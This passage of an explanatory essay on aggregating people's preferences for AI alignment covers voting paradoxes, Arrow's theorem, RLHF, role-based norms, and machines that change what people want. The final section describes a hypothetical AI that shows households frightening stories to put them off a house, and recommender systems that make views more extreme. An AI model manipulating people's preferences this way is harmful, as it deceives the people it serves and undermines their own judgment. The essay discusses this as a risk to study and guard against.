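If an option earns two points for each first choice and one for each second choice, the reserve wins with 25 points, against 24 for the flats and 20 for the beach. If the machine instead drops the option with the fewest first choices, the reserve is eliminated, and the beach then beats the flats by 12 votes to 11.

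A third method compares the options in pairs. The beach beats the flats by 12 to 11, the flats beat the reserve by 13 to 10, and the reserve beats the beach by 15 to 8, so each option loses to one of the others. If the machine ignores the closest result, the flats win. All three are well-known voting methods, and each picks a different winner.

Strategic voting is possible here too. When the machine drops the least popular option, the beach wins, which is the worst result for the nine voters who want flats. If two of them pretend that the reserve is their first choice, the machine drops the flats instead of the reserve, and the reserve beats the beach by 15 to 8. All nine prefer this result, so the two had a reason to mislead the machine that didn't involve envy.

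The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting method can avoid every such difficulty. He considered methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. He required that the group ranking put one option above another if everyone does, and that its order of any two options depend only on how people rank those two. Only methods that let one person dictate the result meet both requirements. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, the usual response is to drop the second requirement, which leaves many reasonable methods that can produce different rankings.

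Korinek and Balwit conclude, more modestly, that an AI system has social alignment if it respects the rankings on which people broadly agree. People may disagree about the beach and the flats, for example, but nearly all would prefer either to a toxic waste dump. Respecting such rankings protects people from the worst outcomes, but it doesn't determine who should get the house.

AI companies already combine people's preferences when they train models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the company trains the main model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Conitzer and colleagues argue that when people disagree, this process combines their views in an opaque or flawed way. They would like companies to choose deliberately how to combine views, and to hear from a representative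 sample of the people the system affects.

Someone comparing two versions of a cover letter will probably prefer the one that is better for the applicant. Nobody asks the other 99 applicants. Even if someone did, they could hardly judge a single letter, because their problem is how many such letters there are.

### Agreed norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that different AI systems should follow different standards suited to their social roles, and that the people with a stake in each role should agree on those standards. They reject the idea that an AI system should serve one combined list of everyone's preferences. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should behave as a good assistant would, even when its user momentarily wants something else.

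Human professions already work this way. A running coach tries to help one runner win, while the referee must not care who wins. The coach need not consider the rivals' disappointment but must not drug them. The town's parade, house and meeting could likewise have different rules, and the machine would not need to be told whether a household's request came from envy or love of the lake.

An assistant helping the 100 applicants could follow the norms of a good careers adviser, who helps people describe what they have done but does not make things up. The system that sorts applications for the employer could follow the norms of a fair examiner, giving every applicant the same short task and ignoring polish that is unrelated to their ability to do the job.

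This seems the most practical of the five approaches, because it does not require a machine to measure envy or compare one person's happiness with another's. But existing norms often rely on limits to how much one person can do. A careers adviser who writes one excellent letter does no harm, but an assistant that sends 500 overnight may use up the time of every recruiter in town while following all the adviser's rules. arXiv needed a cap on submissions for the same reason. Korinek and Balwit warn that AI may harm people in new ways that current norms do not cover.

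People also have to agree on the norms, which brings back bargaining and voting. If the existing lakeside owners write the housing officer's rules, the machine may follow them perfectly and never offer anyone else a house by the lake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to take part, but someone has to decide who has a stake, and they may leave out a family that would move to the town if it could find a home there.

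### Machines that change what people want

A machine can also satisfy people by changing their wants. Russell thinks social media already does this. A system that shows people whatever they are likely to click on can get more clicks by making them more predictable, and he argues that people with more extreme political views are easier to predict.

A machine has an especially strong incentive to take this shortcut when nobody can make more of a good. If people want more bread, a machine can bake it. If ten households want the only lakeside house, the machine can satisfy more than one of them only by getting others to stop wanting the house. A machine that aimed for the highest total satisfaction might therefore show nine of the households stories about damp and mosquitoes to put them off the house. Those households would then be telling the truth when they said they were happy where they were,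 so misreporting would not be a problem.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, calls this a *manipulation externality*. Factory smoke leaves its victims able to object to it, but when one agent manipulates another's preferences, it changes the standard by which anyone would judge whether the victim is worse off. Perrier does not count changes that come from a person's own learning or from public information. If the lakeside house really is damp, publishing a survey that shows this would be acceptable, even though some households might lose interest in the house, but showing them frightening stories chosen to put them off would not.

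Any useful robot changes its owner's life and therefore, to some extent, what the owner wants, so forbidding machines to change people's preferences at all would not work. Russell suggests that machines should learn which ways of changing people's preferences are acceptable to them. Many people would be glad to come back from a year abroad with different tastes, but would object to getting the same tastes from an advertising campaign.

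Russell also considers using machines to make people more caring and less envious. If this worked, everyone would take more pleasure in shared growth and be less unhappy about rank. But he urges extreme caution about deliberately changing people's preferences on a global scale. A company accused of sharing its gains too narrowly could use the same methods to make people mind less. It would be safer for machines to offer such help only to people who ask for it, like the woman who envies her sister and wishes she didn't.
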